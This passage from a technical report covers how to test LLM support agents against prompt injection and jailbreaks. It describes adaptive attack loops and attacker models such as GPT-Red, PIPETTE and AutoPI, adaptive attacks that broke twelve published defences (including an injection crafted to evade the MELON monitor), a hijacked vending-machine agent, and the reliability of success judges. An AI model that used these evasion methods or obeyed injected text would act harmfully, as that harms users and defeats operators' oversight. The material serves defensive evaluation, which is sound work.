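The comparison between models is less reliable than the comparison between attack families. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, so some of the rise in persuasion's success rate from 0.42% to 7.63% could come from a better attacker. Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts. Among tree-search attempts that got an answer, success rates were much closer, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1.

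None of these figures is an estimate for the support assistant, because Franco sent harmful requests to models that had no operator instructions, filters or tools, whereas the injected ticket contains only requests for the assistant's everyday actions.

Known techniques also work much better on some models than on others. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. In June and July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

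Of the random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker who already has their tooling would spend about $58 to find one against Grok 4.5 and $278 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 combinations was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

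All of these attacks were static, meaning that no prompt changed in response to the target. But Timm and colleagues mostly adapted the published techniques rather than copying the prompts, because they expected developers to have patched the widely circulated wordings. A scan that replays famous prompts word for word could therefore find no problems in a model that new combinations of the same techniques would break with little effort. A good static set needs newly written examples of old techniques, both alone and in combination.

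To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area. They tested a combination on a larger set only if it worked on at least half. This is a sensible way to find reliable jailbreaks, but it would be a poor way to test the support assistant. It would discard an attack that works on one ticket in twenty, even though an attacker can easily open twenty tickets.

### What a clean scan is worth

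A clean scan means that the chosen attacks never triggered the detection rules in the channels tested, over the number of attempts made. If the set includes attacks that succeeded in earlier rounds, this is good evidence that those failures have not returned. It is weak evidence that the application would resist someone who studies the company's refund process and writes a new attack for it, because defences that withstand static attacks often fail against adaptive ones.

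A replayed attack that succeeds is much stronger evidence than one that fails. OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers know the published attacks, so an attempt is likely wherever outsiders can write to the input directly. If a prompt from a free library extracts another customer's record through a support ticket, the company need not debate whether anyone would be clever enough to find that attack.

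Scanning is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and catches changes that nobody would think to investigate. A company that rents its model can receive a new version with different weaknesses. Franco found, for example, that from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while persuasion became far more effective overall. A change to the application can also introduce weaknesses, for instance by letting attachments bypass the detector. Replaying last month's PDF attack would expose that mistake.

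Scans also cover attackers who copy a prompt from a forum and try it on every chatbot they can find. Doing this testing by hand wastes people's time. A team with two weeks to test the support assistant should let a program send the Base64 tickets and spend its own time on the refund rules, the account lookup and any attacks the scan logged as partial successes.

OWASP recommends scanning at least before each deployment and reviewing the attacks and detection rules as techniques and the application change. The review matters because developers may adjust a detector until it blocks every attack in the test set. The pass rate then rises even if reworded versions of those attacks work as well as before. Withholding some attacks from the detector's developers makes this problem easier to notice.

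## Attacks that adapt to the system under test

In an adaptive attack, each new attempt draws on how the system responded to earlier ones. For example, a customer attacking the support assistant would reword the paragraph after a ticket was ignored, open another ticket and see whether anything changed. Franco's iterative refinement and tree search were both adaptive attacks.

### Propose, score, select, update

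Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. Applied to the ticket attack, one pass might look like this:

1. Propose. The attacker writes several versions of the paragraph that asks for customer B's record.
2. Score. The attacker sends each version in a ticket and grades the result. A version that the assistant ignores gets 1 out of 10, one that triggers the account lookup gets 6, and one that also gets the record emailed out gets 10.
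3. Select. The attacker keeps the versions with the best scores.
4. Update. The attacker works out what the best versions have in common, such as posing as a billing procedure, and uses that to write the next batch.

The loop needs a score with values between failure and success. If every early attempt is scored only as a failure, the attacker cannot tell which one came closest and has to guess what to try next.

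In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) measured how much feedback helps an attacker. They gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to a target and had it either make independent attempts or see the result of each attempt before writing the next. With feedback, it broke more scenarios for the same number of queries, and the advantage was clearest when it was allowed many queries.

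*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "adaptive" in two senses. Some mean that the attacker knows which defence is in place and plans around it, while others mean that the attacker revises the attack after each attempt. A test can include either without the other.

Attackers can succeed more often when they know how a defence works, as tests of a defence called MELON show. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the retrieved text, so MELON flags an injection. An automated search by Nasr and colleagues beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about it. With a full description of the defence, the search found injections that told the model to behave normally if it was summarising, and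 the success rate rose to 95%.

### Four ways to run the loop

Gradient methods need access to the model's parameters. The attacker calculates how swapping each token would change the probability of the desired output, makes the most promising swap and repeats. A well-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to tune a 20-token suffix. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and tried one against only a single defence. Agents are even harder to attack this way because they alternate between writing text and calling tools, and an attacker cannot calculate a gradient through a tool call.

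Reinforcement learning trains a model to write attacks. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model five tries at a scenario and returned the target's response and a score after each one. The model went through 32 such sessions per scenario, and training then made it more likely to write the kinds of text that scored above average. Against one defence, the model's first attempts all failed. Midway through training it produced a few that partly worked, and it quickly refined them into a reliable attack.

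Search with a language model improves the attack text while leaving the attacking model unchanged. A program gives a model, called the mutator, some earlier attempts with their results and prompts it to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the mutator and requested eight new versions at a time, which a second model rated from 1 to 10. Their program sorted the attempts into groups by length and by how much they differed from the others, then kept the best in each group. A rule like this helps keep variants of one early success from crowding out all other attempts.

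People can run the whole loop themselves. Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants together beat all 40 challenges. Participants typed an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as they happened, and got an automatic verdict. Shorter attacks earned more points, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge also won $200, which another participant could take by finding a shorter one. This gave people a reason to keep working on challenges that someone had already beaten.

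Automated attackers exploit mistakes in the scoring as readily as weaknesses in the target. One trained attacker raised its score by repeating a word many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues ran these attacks against 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the automated method they thought most likely to work. The table gives the best automated result for each.

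| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which parts of the input the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to block known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injection | Every case tested |
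| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Three detectors that screen text for attacks | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A detector of the same kind | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares tool calls across two runs | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

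The clearest comparisons come from defences tested against both static and adaptive attacks on the same benchmark, AgentDojo. Its static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The adaptive search, run on 80 of the benchmark's scenarios, succeeded more than 95% of the time against all three.

The successful attacks were often unremarkable. One attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which doesn't stop this attack because the model treats the harmful action as part of that request. Attacks that got past the detectors read like ordinary office notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of genuine email.

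These percentages are not estimates of how many malicious tickets would get through. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power, and when they attacked detectors, their search also used the detector's verdict and confidence score, which a customer writing a ticket would not see. The table also can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original evaluation, so the tasks differed.

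The results show why a clean scan is weak evidence. A buyer who hears that a detector lets through 1% of attacks should ask whether the attacker in that test could see the detector's verdicts and revise the attacks. A defence that holds up under adaptive attack has passed a much harder test, but the result applies only to an attacker with that budget and those methods. According to Nasr and colleagues, an evaluation can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken.

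### A model trained to attack other models

Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described an attacker model trained on a far larger scale. The company uses the model only internally, to find prompt injections and generate training data for its products. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model.

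GPT-Red was trained through self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models improve against each other. Each round begins with an ordinary task, an attack goal and one place where an outsider's text could plausibly appear, such as an email body or a search result. GPT-Red writes an injection, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. Automatic checks then reject the final version if it breaks the rules, for example by altering text an outsider could not reach. GPT-Red is rewarded if the attack works, and the defender is rewarded if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another.

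OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public contest that it had not seen in training. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent takes messages over Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation in which it could test messages and see the resulting tool calls. It then achieved all three of its goals on the live machine: it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack included fake metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

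The vending machine attack is the most relevant result for the support assistant. An outsider who can guess roughly how the assistant works can build an imitation and try thousands of unsuccessful attacks on it without triggering an alert. The company might see only the final ticket, so monitoring that counts suspicious attempts offers little protection against this attacker.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reports that direct injections written by GPT-Red then worked on GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time. This figure measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training data, and it does not cover indirect injections such as text hidden in tickets.

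Other results from the same work are less extreme. GPT-Red's indirect injections against GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues also kept some of the strongest indirect attacks and whole categories of task out of training. On those sets, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. Operators can therefore expect a model trained this way to resist familiar attacks much better than unfamiliar ones.

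### People and machines compared

In the study by Nasr and colleagues, people did better than the automated search on a selected subset of scenarios and defences, collectively succeeding in 100% of cases compared with 69%. OpenAI's figures suggest the opposite, but the two comparisons differ in almost every respect, including how they count human success.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest that produced OpenAI's human attacks. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a computer. In most of them, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Participants could choose their models and scenarios, and could test a text and read the response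 before submitting the text for judging. The contest included GPT-5.1 only in the second of its two main waves.

The 13% is probably an average over individual human attacks, although OpenAI presents it as a share of scenarios. For later testing, Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, and 109 of the attacks they kept had beaten GPT-5.1. Participants must therefore have beaten it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. Wallace and colleagues also describe their version of the comparison in terms of average success rates. OpenAI ran its test on an internal copy of the contest, which could explain some of the difference.

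| | Nasr and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How human success counts | At least one of many participants succeeds | Probably the average human attack |
| Human result | 100% | 13% |
| Automated attacker | Search using an ordinary model | A model trained specifically to attack |
| Automated result | 69% | 84% |
| Target | Models protected by published defences | GPT-5.1 |

The two results are compatible because a large crowd can find at least one working attack in every scenario even if most of its attacks fail. Neither study compared GPT-Red with a crowd given the same target, information and time, so nobody knows which would do better.

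Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which has no special training as an attacker. When it had to write a single injection without access to the target, it did about as well as the people. It did much better when it could practise on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Much of GPT-Red's apparent advantage over people therefore comes from practice.

### Where people are still needed

Automated systems are now good at finding effective wording for an attack when the goal and the location of the injected text are fixed. They also find some of the same techniques as people. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a technique in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's plan as its own. Participants in the contest also used this technique. It succeeded in 4.3% of about 13,900 attempts, the highest rate among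 the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

GPT-Red starts with the goal and the entry point already chosen. Somebody first has to notice that customers can write in the name field or that the assistant opens attachments without scanning them. Wallace and colleagues say their result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would never try.

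GPT-Red has also had less training on attacks that unfold over several messages, attacks hidden in images, and jailbreaks. The contest offers little evidence about long conversations either, because each attack had only one turn to work. Human testers should spend time on these areas, and on attacks that combine an injection with an ordinary software flaw, like the chain CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. They are also better placed to look for abuses of the business rules. A customer might split one large refund into several that each fall below the limit, or write a ticket that persuades a tired support worker to approve the assistant's suggestion.

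A large crowd produces less varied attacks than its size suggests. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity in the contest. One person submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that presented everything as a simulation with its own control panel, and together these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. But the number of successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the contest ended well before participants ran out of working attacks.

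Dziemian and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on the other models. The 44 attacks they had kept that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who develops attacks on a resistant model can therefore expect many of them to work on other models, but attacks collected from a weak model may be nearly useless against a strong one.

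### Thousands of successes from a few techniques

Automated attackers tend to repeat themselves more than people do. Once training has rewarded an attack, the easiest way to earn the reward again is to use the same technique on the next task. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied.

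He and colleagues studied how the repetition affects defences built from the attacks. They compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, two published tools that use reinforcement learning to write injections. They ran each tool against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. On the Llama model the tools were close, with 1,783 and 1,671 successful attacks.

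The researchers then trained fresh copies of each model to resist one of the collections. They used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy correct behaviour. Finally, they ran three new attacks, two of them adaptive, on 40 scenarios from AgentDojo. The table shows in how many scenarios the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the trained model.

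| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

In three of the four setups, the larger collection produced the weaker defence, but only the first difference is large. The others are one or two scenarios. The test was also unusually hard. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose these 40 scenarios because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment supports the claim that a larger collection of successful attacks need not produce a better defence, but it is too small to show that it usually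 produces a worse one.

He and his colleagues blame this at least partly on repetition. Both tools try to encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text while keeping the same trick. The resulting training data may contain thousands of versions of one idea.

To measure how varied the techniques were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They grouped the descriptions into a dictionary of basic techniques and had another model rate, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained injections from an unseen attack. RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on the Llama model. PISmith's stopped improving after the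 first two measurements. These results fit the explanation, although the unseen injections all came from one family, which imitates the markers between turns of a conversation.

Their own system, PIPETTE, uses the same rating to reward new techniques. If E is the rating, from 0 to 1, of how well known techniques explain an attack, and s is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, the extra reward is

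s × (1 − E).

A failed attack gets no extra reward. A successful attack that rewords an old trick has an E close to 1 and gets almost none, while one that uses a new trick can get close to the full reward. PIPETTE periodically rebuilds the dictionary so that tricks are no longer rewarded as new after they have been found. Its dictionaries reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on the Llama model.

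Most companies don't train their own models, but they use successful attacks to tune detectors and check repairs. If all 500 attacks in a collection present the request as an urgent message from an administrator, blocking them might leave the support assistant vulnerable to an attack that uses a fake error message. A test report should therefore give both the number of successful attacks and the number of different techniques they used.

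### Covering techniques on purpose

PIPETTE discovers its techniques as it goes, whereas AutoPI, the tool presented in *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), starts with a list. It works through a taxonomy of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 finer variants, based on how the attacker constructs the injected text. One class imitates a trusted source, another gives the model a social reason to comply, and a third disguises the text through encoding or a change of language.

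For each scenario, AutoPI can begin with a known attack. It then uses a language model to write one short injection for every variant in the taxonomy. When an injection fails, a judge model reads the record of the run and describes what went wrong, for instance that the agent treated the text as data. AutoPI uses this diagnosis to write up to three more injections of the same type. By default, AutoPI stops at the first success in a scenario. Damianakis and Psounis count a technique as covered if it succeeded at least once anywhere in the benchmark.

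In a comparison of four public attackers on AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target, AutoPI's full sweep succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques. The next best, PIMiner, succeeded with 22. But AutoPI broke only 42.9% of the scenarios, while Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, broke 84.1% with the same amount of compute. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority. When AutoPI skipped the sweep and spent its attempts refining one strong starting attack, it broke 68.2% of scenarios but succeeded with only 20 techniques. Testers should refine the strongest attack available to find out whether an attacker can get in, and run the sweep to find out how many different ways in there are.

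AutoPI's lead in coverage is smaller than it appears, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a technique. When compared at 98 successes each, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4. The scoring could also favour AutoPI, since the same researchers created the taxonomy, built the attacker around it and used it to measure coverage. They reduced this risk by having a separate model label each attack from its text alone. They also measured variety without the taxonomy, and on that measure AutoPI led clearly only in the harder scenarios, which the standard attack had failed to break. Nobody has yet trained a defence on AutoPI's attacks to see whether the extra coverage makes the defence stronger.

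Separate evidence suggests that a general adaptive search can miss a serious weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only injections that imitate a new turn in the conversation, the figure fell to 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently did not use it enough.

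For the support assistant, testers could keep a grid with scenarios down the side and the six classes across the top. Each cell would record how many attempts they made and whether any worked. An empty cell would mark a combination they had not tested, which an overall success rate does not show.

### What an ordinary organisation can run

Organisations mostly cannot use the most powerful attackers. The table covers the attackers in this section that an organisation might consider. Damianakis and Psounis measured or estimated the GPU times on AgentDojo, and the times include any training.

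| Attacker | Availability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | OpenAI only | A training run on the scale of a major model's |
| Gradient attacks | Anyone, for models with public parameters | Up to hundreds of thousands of queries |
| Search by Nasr and colleagues | No public code, but a skilled team could rebuild it | Often hundreds of runs per scenario |
| Climbing the Hill | Public | At least 4.7 GPU-seconds per attempt |
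| PIMiner | Public | 14.5 GPU-seconds per attempt |
| AutoPI | Public | 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt |
| Public contest | Anyone with a platform and a safe copy of the system | $20,000 to $40,000 in prizes, plus staff and model fees |

AutoPI is the cheapest of the public research tools in the table. Its full run on AgentDojo made about 305,000 attempts across 946 scenarios and took 96 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost less than $200.

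For a company that rents its model, the bigger expense is likely to be running its own application. Testing twelve scenarios for the support assistant would take at most 1,596 runs with one injection per variant, or 6,348 in the full version with refinements. At five cents per run in model fees, that is at most about $80 or $317. The company would also have to write a connector that files the ticket, starts the assistant, checks whether customer B's record left the system and restores the test data, which could easily cost more in staff time than all the runs. Promptfoo's adaptive attacks are another option, particularly for a team that already uses Promptfoo for scans.

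Damianakis and Psounis also tested one of the newest models, Claude Haiku 5.5, on 97 scenarios, and adaptive attacks did little better than a static one. A single static attack broke four scenarios. AutoPI's full sweep, with hundreds of adaptive attempts per scenario, broke six, while PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke five each. Haiku 5.5 may be hard to attack, but AutoPI was also limited by the mid-sized open model that wrote its injections, and the researchers did not try a stronger one. A clean result from AutoPI gives a company better evidence than a clean scan, but the company still knows little about how its application would hold up against an attacker with a more capable model.

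Using a stronger model to write the attacks may help, though commercial models sometimes refuse, even for a legitimate test. Damianakis and Psounis ran their model locally, so no provider's safeguards applied, but they still had to word some requests neutrally to avoid refusals.

Human contests are cheap per attempt. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe awarded $40,000 in prizes, or about 15 cents per attempt and $4.63 per successful attack, excluding the cost of the platform and the models. Few companies could attract hundreds of skilled attackers to a helpdesk tool, and those that could would first need to prepare a copy with fictitious customers. Since a small minority of participants did most of the attacking in that contest, hiring two or three experienced testers may provide a good part of the benefit.

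Those testers will work faster with a display that shows every tool call as it happens, like the one Nasr and colleagues gave their participants.

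## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Every success rate depends on a judge, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt reached the attacker's goal. For the ticket that asks for customer B's record, the judge could be a script that searches outgoing mail, or a language model or tester that reads the log of the run. These judges can disagree about the same run. When real successes are rare, an automatic judge that is right 98% of the time can report several times as many successes as there were.

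### Three kinds of judge

A state check is ordinary code that inspects what a run changed, such as the outgoing mail, the refund records or the customer database. A model judge is a language model that receives the transcript, including the tool calls, and a written rubric that defines success. A person can read the same transcript and look up anything missing from it.

| Harm in the support assistant | State check | Model judge | Person |
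|---|---|---|---|
| B's record goes to the attacker | Reliable if it searches the captured mail for B's planted details | Usually works, but may mistake a lookup or a warning for a leak | Works, but slowly |
| A refund breaks the rules | Reliable if the code includes the rules | Misses it if the evidence, such as an earlier refund, is outside the transcript | Works with access to the order history |
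| A reply invents a warranty term | Cannot detect it without a known phrase to search for | Works if the rubric includes the real terms | Works |
| The assistant opens accounts it has no reason to open | Misses it if it looks only at the final state | Works if the transcript shows every call | Works |
| A reply pressures a worker into approving a refund | Detects the refund but not the pressure | Uncertain | The best choice |

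State checks take few resources to run, and persuasive text from an attacker can't change how they judge an outcome, but they detect only what their author anticipated. If the assistant wrote B's phone number out in words, a search for the digits would miss it. AgentDojo checks outcomes automatically, but Nasr and colleagues found cases in their contest where the check failed, and they had people rule on participants' appeals.

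*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a study of how to evaluate agents that operate computers, points out that scoring only the final state misses how the agent got there. An assistant that opened twenty accounts before correctly closing a ticket would pass that check. Testers can catch this by also checking the log of tool calls.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks on coding agents with both kinds of automatic judge. The average success rate was 19.6% according to a model judge and 15.4% according to state checks. The gap doesn't show which judge was right, because the two measured different things. The state checks looked for specific evidence, such as a network request to the attacker or a change to a protected file. The model judge decided whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions.

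For the support assistant, it makes sense to use state checks for every harm that leaves a trace and a model judge for harms that exist only in the wording of a reply. People can then review the runs that either method flags and a sample of the rest.

### Partial success

Many attacks partly succeed. Suppose the company holds outgoing mail for ten minutes so that staff can cancel a suspicious message, and testers send the ticket attack 100 times and record how far each run gets.

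| Furthest point the run reached | Runs | Success rate if this and everything above it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker received B's record | 5 | 5% |
| The email entered the queue, and an alert led a worker to cancel it | 3 | 8% |
| The assistant tried to send the email, but a hard limit blocked it | 7 | 15% |
| The assistant looked up B's account and stopped | 10 | 25% |
| The assistant repeated the instruction without acting on it | 15 | 40% |
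| The assistant ignored the instruction | 60 | Not counted |

The same 100 runs can therefore give a reported success rate anywhere from 5% to 40%. The 40% figure is hard to defend because it counts runs in which the assistant quoted the injection to warn the worker, which is what it should do. Nguyen and colleagues tell their model judge that noticing, quoting or reasoning about injected text does not count as a compromise.

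The blocked emails are more informative because the attack worked on the model and only the hard limit prevented a leak. If a developer later relaxes that limit, the same attack could leak data in all seven runs. *VPI-Bench* (2025), which tests computer-operating agents against instructions displayed on the screen, scores attempted and completed attacks separately. A report on the support assistant should do the same, since the first figure describes the model and the second describes the whole application.

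OWASP allows a test to pass when an attack succeeds but triggers an alert, provided that the response is fast enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. Whether it is fast enough depends on the harm, because staff can often reverse a refund the next day but can't recall a delivered email. The response also depends on somebody being on duty, so testers should time actual responses, including at night, before they count an alert as protection.

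Testers also have to decide whether an attack counts as a success only if the agent finishes the user's task too. Participants in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's. To compare them, the researchers counted the attacker's task alone. That is the better default for the support assistant, because B's record is gone whether or not the worker's ticket gets closed.

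### How often automatic judges are wrong

Nasr and colleagues warn that model judges can be unreliable because they are machine-learning models too, with weaknesses an attacker can exploit. An attacker can also exploit a simple numerical score. The attacker that raised its score by repeating a word wrote both the phrase that the target had to output and the text around it. Its score rose as the target became more likely to output the phrase, and repetition made that more likely because language models tend to continue repeated text.

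Judges also make mistakes when nobody is exploiting them. Two figures describe these mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly flags as successes, and the miss rate is the share of real successes that it fails to flag. Several studies provide enough data to estimate one or both:

- Timm and colleagues compared their judge of harmful answers with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts.
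- *ATTCK-R* (2026) used 300 conversations from a test of long jailbreaks, labelled by two doctoral students in cybersecurity.
- *SARSteer* (2025) used 500 responses from models that take audio input.
- *SynChain* (2026) used 100 logs of attacks on computer-operating agents.
- *PISmith* (2026), which introduced the attacking tool of that name, used 200 responses to prompt injections.

| Study | False positive rate | Miss rate |
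|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| *ATTCK-R* | About 12% | About 15% |
| *SARSteer* | 13.7% (43 of 314) | 1.6% (3 of 186) |
| *SynChain* | About 6% or 11% | None missed |
| *PISmith* | At least 2% | None missed |

The last two rows look worse here than in the original papers. *SynChain* reports 96% agreement with people and four false positives. It doesn't say how many of the 100 attacks failed, but its agreement statistic fits only 36 or 68 failures, so the judge wrongly flagged about 11% or 6% of them. *PISmith* divides its four disagreements by all 200 responses and calls the resulting 2% an upper bound on the false positive rate. It is a lower bound, because the correct denominator is the number of failed attacks, which can't be more than 200. A tester who reads "98% agreement" should ask for the false positive and false negative rates separately.

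The type of mistake also varies. All 43 false positives in *SARSteer* were responses that refused the request and then discussed the topic, for example by explaining the danger. In *PISmith*, all four disagreements involved partial or ambiguous successes. Timm and colleagues' judge missed 33% of real successes in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity. Changing the judge model can matter as much. In *ATTCK-R*, the F1 score, which combines missed successes and false flags, ranged from 62% to 86% across three models.

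*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four published judges with human labels on jailbreak responses. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. But people had labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the sample left out most of the obvious refusals. The result shows that the four judges are poor at rechecking doubtful cases, but it is weaker evidence of their accuracy over a whole scan. Of the 6,642 responses that the first judge flagged, people rated only 1,437 as harmful.

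False positives accumulate when an attack makes many attempts and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. The same study included Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after correction for false positives.

Adding more judges is not a complete solution. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Judges can also differ widely in strictness. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, five judges rated the same attempts, and the share they rated harmful ranged from 20% to 66.5%, depending on the judge.

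A judge that makes different errors on different systems can rank them falsely. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false flags on the second, so it reports success rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. The same could happen between two releases of the support assistant if the newer model explains its refusals at greater length and the judge mistakes more of them for successful attacks.

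A faulty rubric can be worse than a weak judge. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic pass/fail check flagged none of 100 conversations, in which people found 23 defects. These were quality problems rather than attacks, but the cause is relevant to security tests. In 114 of a later 220 conversations, the model judge's notes described faults in the cart or the order confirmation. Its rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge filed 113 of these under brand voice. The pass/fail check did not use the rubric scores. When testers trigger a harm by hand to check a detection rule, they should also confirm that the final report records the harm as a failure.

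Human labels are also imperfect. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 jailbreak responses and agreed on 93.43% of them. Timm and colleagues reduced this problem by having people re-examine every case where the judge and the human label differed, without seeing the earlier labels. For the support assistant, most disagreements should disappear if the testers decide in advance whether a lookup without an email counts as a successful attack.

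### Correcting for a judge's errors

Even a good judge can mislead when successes are rare. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts, of which 5 truly succeed. The judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures:

- From the 5 successes, it flags 4.5 on average.
- From the 995 failures, it flags 19.9.
- In total it flags 24.4 attempts and reports a success rate of about 2.4%.

The true rate is 0.5%, so the report overstates it almost fivefold. About four in five flags are false because failed attacks far outnumber successful ones, which leaves many more of them to misjudge.

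If testers know the judge's error rates, they can reverse the calculation. The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge catches, here 90%. The correction is

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

In the example, this gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.005, or 0.5%. Statisticians have used this formula for medical tests since 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), and show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. This judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out at a true rate of about 17%.

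*ATTCK-R* states that judge errors shift its attack success rates by only about 2.5 percentage points, but with the error rates it gives, that holds only if the true rate is between roughly 35% and 54%. At a true rate of 5%, the measured rate would be about 16%.

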